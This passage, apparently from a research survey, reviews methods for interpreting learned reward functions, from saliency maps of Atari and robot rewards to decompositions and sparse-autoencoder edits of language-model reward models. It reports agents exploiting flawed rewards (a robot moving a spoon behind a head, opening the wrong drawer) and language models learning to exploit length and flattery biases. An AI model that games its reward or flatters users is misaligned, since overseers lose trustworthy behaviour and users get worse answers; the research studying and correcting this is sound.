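Michaud and colleagues then moved the reward network to TwoGoals, which has a goal in each corner. The network now output about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly below 0 for everything else, when the correct values were 1 and 0. Agents trained on these outputs still earned almost the same true reward as agents trained on the true reward.

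They call this luck, and the rule 1 − n explains it. The rule gives 0 when the agent stands on one of two goals (n = 1) and −1 otherwise (n = 2). These values are the true rewards minus 1, and subtracting the same amount from every step doesn't change which policy is best if all episodes have the same length. The actual outputs were closer together than 0 and −1, but this is a change of scale, which doesn't affect the best policy either.

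Other changes to the environment would be disastrous. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes every goal when the agent touches it. The network would then give a reward of about 1 at each step, so the agent would learn to seek out the object and would never reach a goal.

### The ball and the score display

Michaud and colleagues trained networks on Atari games to predict from s′ alone whether the player had just scored a point. The saliency maps mainly highlighted the ball in Breakout and the score display in Seaquest. Seaquest updates its score at the same step as the reward, so a network can detect a reward from a change in the digits without being able to read them. Breakout updates its score one step later, too late to help predict the reward.

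Removing the display confirmed the maps. The Breakout network's predictions stayed the same, and the Seaquest network's became very noisy. Michaud and colleagues then trained agents for 10 million steps on the true reward or the learned one, with and without the display. These are the true returns:

| Environment | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
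| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

Removing the score reduced the return from the learned reward by 24% in Seaquest and by 37% in Breakout, although the saliency maps implied that only the Seaquest agent would do worse. Relative to the true reward, the Seaquest network appears to do better without the score, its main source of information.

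That last comparison is weak evidence. Agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the score display, even though removing it can't change that reward. Part of each drop therefore comes from the change in what the agent sees or from variation between runs. The Amidar agent also played worse when researchers tampered with its score. The table has one figure per setting and no measure of spread. A cleaner test would hide the score from the reward network but leave it visible to the agent.

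In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), Brown, Goo and colleagues made occlusion maps of Atari rewards learned from ranked demonstrations. They hid the score and number of lives during training so that the network couldn't use them. Their Seaquest map highlighted nearby enemies and the player's submarine. This work came before that of Michaud and colleagues, who believed they were the first to apply saliency methods to reward networks.

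In the games Hero and Pong, a sensible saliency map did not guarantee a good learned reward. The Hero map highlighted the player's character, an explosion and a wall, but the agent trained on that reward scored 0, while the best demonstration had scored 13,235. The Pong map mostly highlighted the ball, but the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner.

### Robot rewards with the wrong sign

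Wrong inputs had much worse consequences in three simulated robot tasks. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks on 52,326 comparisons between pairs of recorded attempts. Test accuracy is the share of new comparisons the network gets right.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
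|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards also scored these bad policies above the good ones, so poor training of the agents can't be the reason.

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The gradients showed that the reward rose with one of the differences between the positions of the arm's tip and the target, when it should have fallen. The reward also rose slightly with the speed of the joints, which mattered a lot because spinning makes the joints move very fast. For example, if the gradient is 0.1 for a speed that varies by 100, and 1 for a distance that varies by 0.5, the speed can add 10 to the reward and the distance only 0.5. A gradient map would still make the distance look ten times as important. Tien and colleagues avoided this mistake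 by plotting the range of each input next to its gradient.

In the feeding task, the network had learned to reduce the signed difference between the spoon and the mouth instead of its absolute value. In nearly all training attempts, the spoon approached the face from the front, where the two values are the same. The robot therefore earned more reward by moving the spoon behind the person's head.

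The gradients explain these failures convincingly, but Tien and colleagues already knew the true reward and had seen what the robots did. Someone with only the saliency map would have to decide which of its oddities would ruin the policy and which would be harmless, as in TwoGoals.

### Potential shaping changes the map and not the policy

Potential shaping shows why a saliency map can't settle this. Let Φ give every state a number, called its potential, and replace the reward R with

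R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a route from s₀ to s_T, each potential in between enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the added terms come to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The agent can't change where it starts, and the first term shrinks to zero over an endless episode. In episodes that end, the usual requirement is that final states have a potential of zero. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same. The gradients do not:

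∂R′/∂s = ∂R/∂s − ∇Φ(s)

∂R′/∂s′ = ∂R/∂s′ + γ∇Φ(s′).

Because Φ can be any function of the state, shaping can make any part of the state look important.

Suppose an agent travels from a start to an end in two steps, through A or B, with γ = 0.9. The input y is its sideways position, which is 0 at the start and the end, −1 at A and +1 at B. The reward is 0 for the first step and 0.95 − 0.05y for the second, which is 1 from A and 0.9 from B. We then add the potential Φ = 10y. For comparison, the last column omits the potential and instead raises the reward for the step from B to the end by 0.2.

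| | Original reward | With shaping | One reward raised by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to A | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| A to end | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Start to B | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| B to end | 0.9 | −9.1 | 1.1 |
| Discounted total through A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Discounted total through B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Better route | A | A | B |

Reward shaping changes every reward by 9 or 10 but leaves both routes' totals the same. The small change affects only one reward, but it changes which route is best.

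In both cases, the saliency map is a misleading guide to behaviour. On the second step, the derivative of the original reward with respect to the current y is −0.05. Shaping changes it to −10.05, so y looks 201 times as important although the agent behaves as before. With the raised reward, the second step earns 1.05 + 0.05y, so the derivative is +0.05. A map of absolute values looks the same as the original map, even though the agent now goes the other way.

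All three maps are faithful to the reward function, since moving y changes its output by those amounts. But they don't show whether the agent's behaviour depends on y, which is what an auditor of the reward usually wants to know.

Some current robot systems use shaping on purpose. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on 35 million samples and applies policy-invariant shaping so that its frequent signals guide the robot without changing the task. Engineers who add a potential themselves can map it separately because they know what it is. Shaping that a network has learned from its data is harder to deal with. It can arise, for example, because people tend to approve of partial progress.

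### EPIC distance

Michaud and colleagues suggest that better methods could start from EPIC, a distance between reward functions that Gleave and colleagues designed to ignore shaping. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. If shaping has lowered the reward for leaving s by Φ(s), it has also lowered the average reward for leaving s, and subtracting that average cancels the change. The term for s′ works the same way, and the last term removes what is left. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is

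√((1 − ρ) / 2).

It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones. Changes of scale don't affect it.

The measure's result depends on the chosen transitions, as a maze experiment shows. Gleave and colleagues compared several rewards with the true one, using transitions from random play, from expert play and from a mixture of the two. They designed one of these rewards, Mirage, to make the measure misleading. Mirage equals the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it is higher than at the real goal.

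| Reward function | Distance, random play | Distance, expert play | Distance, mixture | True return of trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | below 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

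Distance from the true reward predicted returns well for the learned rewards, but for Mirage it did so only when the transitions included the misleading spot. Tien and colleagues found the same problem in practice. Their networks trained on noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than those trained on clean preferences on the data used to learn the reward, but farther from it on the states the agents later visited.

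Randomness in the environment can also make EPIC distance small between rewards that have opposite best policies. Suppose a reward gives +1 for going left and −1 for going right, and then adds +10 or −10 according to a coin flip that decides the next state. A second reward has the same coin flip but prefers right. The coin flip averages to zero, so it doesn't affect which policy is best, but it accounts for most of the variation in both rewards. Their correlation is therefore 99/101, and their EPIC distance is only 0.10. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of EPIC's type is sound, meaning roughly that a small distance need not imply a small loss relative to the gap in return between the best and worst policies. Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on the loss, but it grows with the size of the reward, including the coin flips.

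EPIC can't explain a single reward, since it only measures the distance between two. Taking the gradients of the standardized reward instead of the raw one would remove shaping from the saliency map. Michaud and colleagues did not try this, and it would create a new problem, because the averages used to standardize the reward pair states that may never follow one another. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows that a 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can produce fewer than 400 transitions. A reward network's outputs for the remaining pairs would be mostly unreliable. The paper proposes a distance that uses additional averages to reduce the effect of missing transitions. In tests that included StarCraft II and a robot simulator, this distance was better than EPIC at recognizing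 rewards that came from the same agent.

### Rewriting the reward before reading it

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use shaping to make a reward easier to read. They search for the potential that gives the simplest equivalent reward:

minimize over Φ: average of |R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)|.

This favours rewards that are zero on most transitions. A second version favours rewards that change little from one step to the next.

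In the two-route example, suppose the search considers only the four transitions in the table and the end has a potential of zero. One of the best solutions sets the potentials of the start, A and B to 0.9, 1 and 0.9. Every reward becomes 0 except the one for going from the start to B, which becomes −0.09, the amount the agent loses by choosing the worse route. The method has removed the misleading nines and tens and left only the part that affects the decision.

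Jenner and Gleave's method worked well on rewards they had shaped themselves. In a 10-by-10 gridworld, they added potential-based shaping to a simple reward for reaching a goal, using several potentials, including a random one. The method recovered something close to the original reward each time.

Learned rewards remained hard to interpret even after rewriting. The goal became somewhat easier to see in a reward network trained on preferences, but the result was still very noisy. For a network trained on demonstrations, shaping could not close the gap between the learned reward and the true one. In the mountain car task, where a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill, the rewritten rewards were simpler but still noisy. This negative result is useful because it means that much of the noise is real error in the reward rather than harmless shaping.

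Jenner and Gleave plotted the rewards themselves and made no saliency maps. They suggest choosing the potential that leaves the fewest non-zero gradients for such maps, which would address the shaping problem directly, but they did not test this. They also warn that two equivalent rewards can differ in how easily an agent learns from them, so training may produce different policies in practice. Few researchers seem to have taken up the idea. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites only their paper when it describes this way of evaluating a reward.

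### Pairs of trajectories

An alternative to saliency maps is to show a person two trajectories and the reward for each. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) gives the example of a car that gets a reward of 4 for driving straight but would get 2 if it swerved, which suggests that the reward function penalizes swerving. Both trajectories start in the same state and come from the simulator, so they contain only situations that could occur.

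A search selects the point where the alternative trajectory branches off from the original, then the alternative's actions and length. It favors pairs of trajectories that differ greatly in reward but are otherwise similar, short and plausible. It also favors branching points where the agent's choice matters, and pairs unlike those already shown.

Wehner and colleagues tested the pairs on a reward learned for a gridworld in which an agent rescues people from a burning building. As a stand-in for a human reader, they trained a small neural network on 800 pairs, described by 46 hand-picked quantities, to predict the rewards of new trajectories. The network predicted much better when trained on pairs from the search than on random pairs. But the correlation between its predictions and the true outputs was at most 0.60, so it accounted for no more than 36% of the variation. No people took part,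 and people may learn from such examples quite differently.

Shaping can distort these pairs too. The two trajectories share a starting point but can end in different states, and the method reports the average reward per step. If the potentials of the two end states differ by 10 and γ is close to 1, shaping changes the comparison by about 3.3 over three steps and by 0.1 over 100. The pairs from the search averaged 2.76 steps. The effect would disappear if both trajectories had to end in the same state after the same number of steps and the method compared discounted totals. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which scores a reward by how well it agrees with people's rankings of behaviour, proves that in endless episodes shaping can't change the order of two sets of trajectories if their starting states have the same distribution.

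### Maps of the reward and maps of the value

*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared saliency maps of rewards with those of value estimates in Gopher, an Atari game in which a farmer protects carrots by hitting a gopher and filling its holes. The agent estimated a separate Q-value for each source of reward. Training it to predict the immediate rewards as well lowered its score by about 8%.

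Lu and colleagues show Grad-CAM maps for a moment when the farmer has just filled a hole. The Q-value map for that reward highlighted the scoreboard. The reward map highlighted the farmer and the ground at the far left, which is closer to the event but not precise. They call the Q-value map an error that puts the effect before the cause, and conclude that reward maps show more about what the agent is doing at the moment.

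One screen is weak evidence, and the Q-value map may be correct, since a value estimate may really depend on the score, as in Huber and colleagues' comparison. Reward maps sometimes highlight the score too, as they do for the Seaquest network. Which map highlights the score probably depends on when the game updates the display. In addition, the reward map explains a predictor trained alongside the agent, and the agent may not use the same information when it acts.

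Value maps do have an advantage when the reward contains shaping. Shaping changes the optimal Q-values to

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

so the difference between two actions in the same state stays the same. In the two-route example, going to A is worth 0.09 more than going to B with or without the potential. A gradient map of that difference would therefore ignore shaping completely. The price is that someone has to train a value function first. The map would then apply only to one environment, and errors in training could again pass for errors in the reward.

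### Robot rewards in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on robot and game rewards mostly doesn't use saliency maps. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write the reward as program code and improve it until it fits expert demonstrations. They report accurate rewards for simulated robots, gridworld tasks and phone apps. People can read and check such code directly, but it doesn't explain a reward that a neural network has already learned. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) has a robot tell its user which part of the task its reward leaves unclear, such as how far to stay from a laptop, and ask for demonstrations of that part. Its study with 12 people compares this with letting users watch the robot and work out the problem themselves.

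The most informative recent test changes a reward model's input. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied Robometer, a general reward model that scores robot videos against a written instruction. The robot had to open the middle drawer of several. Training on Robometer's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but also raised the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures about the same.

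Robometer had passed the usual check, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But in most failures the robot achieved little, which made them easy to recognize. Robometer scored successes above wrong-drawer failures 54% of the time and, calculating from the mix of failures, above the rest about 91% of the time.

Training makes higher-scoring attempts more common, regardless of why they scored well. If it doubles the weight of successes and wrong-drawer failures relative to other attempts, successes rise from 17.2% to about 26% of attempts, and wrong-drawer failures rise from 14.1% to about 21%. Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict, before training, which of three arrangements in a block-stacking task would go wrong. In that arrangement, the share of attempts that stacked the wrong block rose from 20% to 69%, while it did not rise in the other two.

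A saliency map of the drawer video could well mark the moving drawer, which would look right whether or not the instruction named that drawer. Luo and colleagues instead put every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original position, rendered the frames again and had Robometer score the result. This is a kind of occlusion with a realistic replacement, and it tests whether the reward depends on moving the wrong object. When they trained on the new scores, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9.

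The difference carried over to a physical arm running the policies trained in simulation. Wrong-drawer failures made up 8.3% of 120 attempts before this training, 24.2% after training on Robometer's original scores and 10.8% after training on its scores for the re-rendered scenes. The method requires a simulator that can redraw the scene, and someone has to suspect beforehand that the reward credits the wrong object.

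## Decomposing the reward models of language models

Language models also train on learned rewards. If the reward model scores long or flattering answers too highly, the language model learns to write them.

A reward model's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in one vector, so researchers can split it exactly into contributions from the model's layers. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have begun to test whether such contributions predict what happens when someone changes a layer, a feature or a word.

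### From preference pairs to one linear head

Developers usually build a reward model from a trained language model, which reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score for every possible next token. They replace that output with a head that gives a single number. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer a person preferred. The usual objective, which *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes, is the Bradley–Terry loss. It turns the two rewards into a probability that the preferred answer wins,

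P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_preferred − r_rejected)),

and training minimizes −ln P. Rewards of 3 and 1, for example, give P = 88%. Only the difference matters, so training leaves undetermined any amount that depends on the prompt alone, a freedom similar to potential shaping.

The head is linear. If h is the vector of activations at the answer's last token after the final layer, the reward is

r = w·h + b,

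where w holds one learned weight for each number in h, and b is a constant.

### The reward as a sum

A transformer builds h by addition. It starts with a vector e that represents the last token. Each layer ℓ then adds two outputs. One, aₗ, comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The other, mₗ, comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. So

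h = e + Σₗ (aₗ + mₗ),

and multiplying by w gives

r = w·e + Σₗ (w·aₗ + w·mₗ) + b.

A model with 32 layers has 64 of these attention and MLP terms. To explain why one answer scores higher than another, we subtract the lower-scoring answer's terms from the higher-scoring answer's, and b cancels.

Most such models divide h by a measure of its overall size before applying the head. The terms therefore add up to the true reward only if each is divided by that same number. Because this number depends on all the terms, removing one would rescale the others.

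A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives a second way to split the reward r, which works for any linear output. If the SAE's features have directions dᵢ and strengths zᵢ, then r ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ(w·dᵢ) plus a constant. The split is approximate because it omits the part of h that the SAE does not reconstruct. It also applies only to the final vector.

### Late layers in the sum, early layers in the swaps

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) applied the layer split to two open 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, on about 695 preference pairs each. ArmoRM scores 19 qualities and mixes them with weights that depend on the prompt, so it has no single direction w. Nadaf used the average of the 19 directions, so ArmoRM's terms don't add up to the score it outputs.

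The last layers contributed most to the sums. In both models, the final MLP was among the ten largest terms for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category tested. In Skywork, the gap between the two answers' scores reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers.

Nadaf then tested whether large terms mark the layers that matter. The test is activation patching, as in the study of the Leela chess network. It swaps one attention or MLP layer's output on the preferred answer for its output on the rejected one and records how far the reward changes. These are the largest figures for one pair from the helpfulness category in Skywork, whose layers run from 0 to 31:

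| Largest terms in the sum | Largest effects of swapping |
|---|---|
| MLP, layer 31: 5.60 | MLP, layer 0: 30.31 |
| MLP, layer 30: 1.90 | MLP, layer 1: 11.53 |
| MLP, layer 29: 0.91 | Attention, layer 0: 6.09 |

For the correctness pair, the largest effects came from attention in layers 11, 9 and 14. The rank correlations between the size of a term and the effect of swapping, over all 64 components, were:

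| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

This test used one preference pair per category, possibly because swapping every component took about half an hour per pair. The correlations therefore come from only three pairs in each model and could be quite different for other pairs.

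### Why an exact sum can mislead

Redundant paths are enough to produce such a mismatch. Suppose an early layer E outputs 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is not, in a direction that the head ignores. A later layer A outputs 2E, which the head adds to the reward. A backup layer B outputs whatever is missing, max(0, 2E − A), and the head adds that too:

r = A + B.

For a correct answer, E = 1, A = 2 and B = 0, so the reward is 2. For an incorrect answer, all three are 0. We now replace each layer's output for the correct answer with its output for the incorrect one.

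| Layer | Term in the sum | Fall in reward after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 2 |
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |

The sum is exact, and A contributed 2 points, but removing A would not lower the reward because B would supply the same 2 points. E has a term of 0 because it acts only through the other layers, yet removing it would lower the reward.

A term in the sum is the amount that a layer's own output added to the score of this answer. A swap shows what the score would have been if the layer had behaved as it did on the other answer and the later layers had adjusted. Someone who wants to know which layers to edit needs the swap.

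Redundancy of this kind, which Nadaf gives as the explanation, can't fully account for the results. Swapping late MLPs with large terms had almost no effect, yet the final MLP has no later layer that could compensate, so swapping its output at the last token should change w·h by exactly the difference in its term.

The swap probably never reached that token. The two answers usually differ in length, and the library copies activations position by position from the start until the shorter answer ends. If the rejected answer is shorter, the preferred answer's last token keeps its own activations, so a swap in the final layer doesn't change the head's input.

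The same procedure may exaggerate the importance of the early layers. It combines the words of one answer with an early layer's output for the different words at the same positions in the other answer. The largest swap changed the reward by 30.31, while the average gap between the answers in Skywork's helpfulness pairs was 6.4. This suggests that the swap gave the later layers an input unlike those seen in training, more than it copied what made the other answer worse. A fairer test would use many pairs of equally long answers that differ in a few words.

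### SHAP scores and SAE features

Better-controlled tests on ordinary language models also find a gap between attribution and intervention. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP, a family of approximations to Shapley values, on the SAE features of GPT-2 Small. They trained a small classifier on those features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and used SHAP to attribute its output to the features. They then changed the features inside the language model and measured the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

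For a classifier with one hidden layer, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. They did not predict the direction of the effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right. Part of the gap may arise because the scores describe the classifier, while the effects were measured by intervening on the language model, which may use the features differently.

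They also edited sentences so that the cause of a change was known. The scores identified the affected features with an area under the curve of 0.792 when the edit added a clause expressing a sentiment, but 0.520, about the same as guessing, when it deleted the only sentiment word.

A feature in one layer can also affect which few features an SAE keeps active in the next. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) found that deleting one feature in small language models changed the next layer's selection in 74% to 89% of cases. The usual gradient-based prediction misses these changes because it assumes the same features stay active. Accounting for these changes cut the median error for one pair of SAEs from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error of predicting no change. But the corrected features predicted the model's output less accurately in a grammar test.

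*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) measured how far attribution scores were from adding up to the output and how unfaithful they were. The correlations between the two were −0.26 and −0.22 in its two tests, so checking that the scores add up is little help in judging whether they are faithful.

### Rewards for single tokens

Token-level attribution asks how much each word of an answer contributed to the score. Exact Shapley values would require scoring every subset of tokens, or about 10³⁰ subsets for an answer of 100 tokens. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, use a gradient instead. They define a token's influence as the change in reward when a neutral token replaces it, and approximate it by

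Iᵢ ≈ ∇R·(eᵢ − e_neutral),

where eᵢ is the vector that represents the token and ∇R is the gradient of the reward with respect to it.

They apply this to process reward models, which score each step of a solution, and use the results to train language models on mathematics. If a step has reward R, each of its tokens receives

R + 0.5 × R × |Iᵢ| / Σ|I|.

In a step with a reward of 1, a token with 40% of the total influence gets 1.2. These are the average accuracies of one 7-billion-parameter model after training with different rewards:

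| Reward used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 48.0% |
| Final answer and steps | 50.6% |
| Tokens, neutral token: padding | 53.8% |
| Tokens, neutral token: average of the vocabulary | 52.5% |
| Tokens, neutral token: all zeros | 51.4% |
| Tokens, neutral token: end-of-turn marker | 50.3% |

The choice of baseline matters here, as it did for images and time series. When the baseline was the end-of-turn marker, using token scores was slightly worse than using none. Wu and colleagues suggest that this marker tells the reward model that the answer is complete, and so adds information where the method was supposed to remove it.

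Higher accuracy doesn't show that the scores are faithful. The formula uses only the size of Iᵢ, so in a good step, a token that lowered the reward gets the same bonus as one that raised it by the same amount. When Wu and colleagues took the sign into account, accuracy fell to 52.6%. They judged the scores by how well the models trained on them performed, not by replacing tokens and scoring the answers again. Training on randomly shuffled scores would show how much of the gain depends on which tokens get which scores.

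*Grad2Reward* (2026) applies a similar gradient method to language models that act as judges. It multiplies each token's vector by the gradient of the judge's decision, which is equivalent to using a baseline of all zeros.

### Every token as a one-word answer

One can also search for the answer with the highest reward. This is activation maximization with discrete inputs, and it needs no gradient for very short answers. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

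An exhaustive search finds the true maximum, and every candidate is a real token, so the search can't produce the noise that spoiled the optimized game screens. But many tokens are fragments of words or computer code, and such answers are rare in reward models' training data. The method also doesn't extend to longer answers, since Llama 3's vocabulary allows over 16 billion two-token answers.

The search has found differences between reward models that come from their underlying language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) sorted the scored words by the values they express and found consistent differences between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma. The differences persisted in reward models trained for the study, with the source and amount of preference data controlled. They were measured on one-word answers and may be weaker in long ones,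 where many other things affect the score.

### Deleting formatting features

Several studies have applied SAEs to reward models. *SAFER* (2025) used one to find safety-related features. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) trained SAEs on every layer of two process reward models and looked for features that separate solutions with undeserved high scores from normal ones. In one layer, about 3,600 features were still active on average after training, far too many for a person to examine.

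Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, tested what happens when one deletes features. They wrote 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type) and one without. They chose the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting and set them to zero in six reward models. If these features carry a bias towards formatting, deleting them should help when the wrong answer has the better formatting, hurt when the correct one does, and otherwise make little difference. The average accuracies matched this prediction:

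| Answer with better formatting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Neither | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Incorrect answer | 46.2% | 53.5% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows shrank from 41.9 to 29.5 percentage points, so the edit removed about 30% of the effect. Other differences in style, such as length, may explain some of the remaining gap. The edit also replaces the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which by itself changed rewards by about 0.65 to 1.14 points. Reconstructing the activations without deleting anything would separate the effect of the reconstruction from that of the deletion.

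Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3. Sun and colleagues searched only layers 0 to 9, because their SAEs came from the original language model and reconstructed the reward models' later layers badly. Their result shows where the model detects formatting, but the preference for it could arise in later layers. For example, one feature responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text, which a model could detect without favouring it.

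The same features had different effects in different models. Sun and colleagues took the features found in one Skywork model and deleted them from Tulu, a reward model built on the same language model. Tulu's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% when the incorrect answer was better formatted, but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% when the correct answer was. Its overall accuracy dropped by 6.5 points.

### Features that detect finished answers

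An SAE feature can separate high-reward answers from low-reward ones without representing quality. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on a language model's activations for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 0 for overlapping groups and near 1 for clearly separate ones. The score was 0.005 with all 16,384 features and 0.79 after they kept only the features that best distinguished the groups and projected the data onto a two-dimensional map.

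Most of that separation reflected whether the solution was finished. In the high-reward group, 99% of solutions had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% in the other group. A classifier that used only word counts and short phrases had an area under the curve of 0.75 on held-out solutions. Using only three features of the solution's form (its length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether the answer was boxed) gave 0.70, though this figure varied considerably between splits of the data.

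An SAE trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups (score 0.02), even after the same kind of selection. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that their own SAE had fitted the particular solutions it was trained on. They used that SAE to explain a language model, but the same confound could affect any study that looks for "good reasoning" features by comparing high and low rewards.

### Length and flattery

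Behavioural tests, in which researchers edit an answer and score it again, had already shown that reward models can give higher scores to long, flattering or well-formatted answers. Examining a reward model's internals can also help show whether such a bias is separable from how the model scores quality.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried to remove such biases from five reward models. To find a direction for length, they subtracted the average final activations for concise correct answers from those for wordy correct answers and scaled the result to a unit vector, p. They then removed p from h, much as the CoinRun team had removed the buzzsaw feature. Because the head is linear and no later layer can compensate, the reward changes by exactly −(w·p)(p·h). The edit therefore deletes one term from the sum, but it is uncertain whether that term represents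 length.

An older model rewarded wordiness, while several newer ones penalized it, probably because their developers had tried to remove the older bias. Deleting the length term reduced both biases. In the older model, the correlation between length and reward on a separate benchmark fell from 0.611 to 0.067, while average accuracy across the five models fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Similar edits reduced the penalty for expressing uncertainty and, in some models, the preference for answers in certain positions.

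Flattery was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that each model could answer and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Deleting a direction for agreement reduced this, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right, or had other drawbacks. The models seem to represent harmful and helpful agreement along nearly the same direction, which could not have been found from the behavioural scores alone.

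An SAE feature that detects a bias well may still be a poor way to remove it. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with features for attributes such as length and confidence, then edited the reward model's head in two ways. Removing the SAE's direction for an attribute raised accuracy on three tests of bias by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 points, while removing the direction in which activations varied with the feature raised it by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points.

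A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose w = (1, 0.2), and a longer answer changes the activations by (3, 1), which raises the reward by 3.2. If the SAE's direction for length is (0, 1), removing it changes w to (1, 0), and a longer answer still raises the reward by 3. Removing the direction (3, 1) instead changes w to (0.04, −0.12), and the gain falls to 0. The term for the "length" feature was only 0.2 because other features accounted for most of the effect of length.

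Directions named after a concept can also be misleading. Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts and added each one to Skywork's activations. All six raised the reward, including confidence (by 0.77 per unit) and hedging (by 0.71), which are nearly opposites. Agreement raised it most, by 1.00, although Skywork gave flattering answers much lower scores in a behavioural test. That test used only two pairs of answers, so it isn't conclusive. But the confidence and hedging results suggest that the directions share something else, perhaps a component for fluent writing.

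*RewardExplainer* (2026) tests a proposed reason why one answer scores higher than another by editing both answers, without relying on a direction. It adds the behaviour in question to the lower-scoring answer, removes it from the higher-scoring one, and scores both again with the same reward model.

Length and flattery may also be linked inside reward models. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Beigi and colleagues found that answers exploiting either bias occupied nearly the same region of a reward model's activations. A detector trained on one kind of exploit recognized the other, and training a language model to exploit only one bias increased both. This fits poorly with Fein and colleagues' finding that length is easy to remove and flattery is not. The difference may come from the answers, since Fein and colleagues used answers written to differ in one respect, while a language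 model trained to exploit a reward can change many things at once. Researchers could help resolve this by deleting Fein and colleagues' length direction and measuring flattery in a language model trained on the edited reward.
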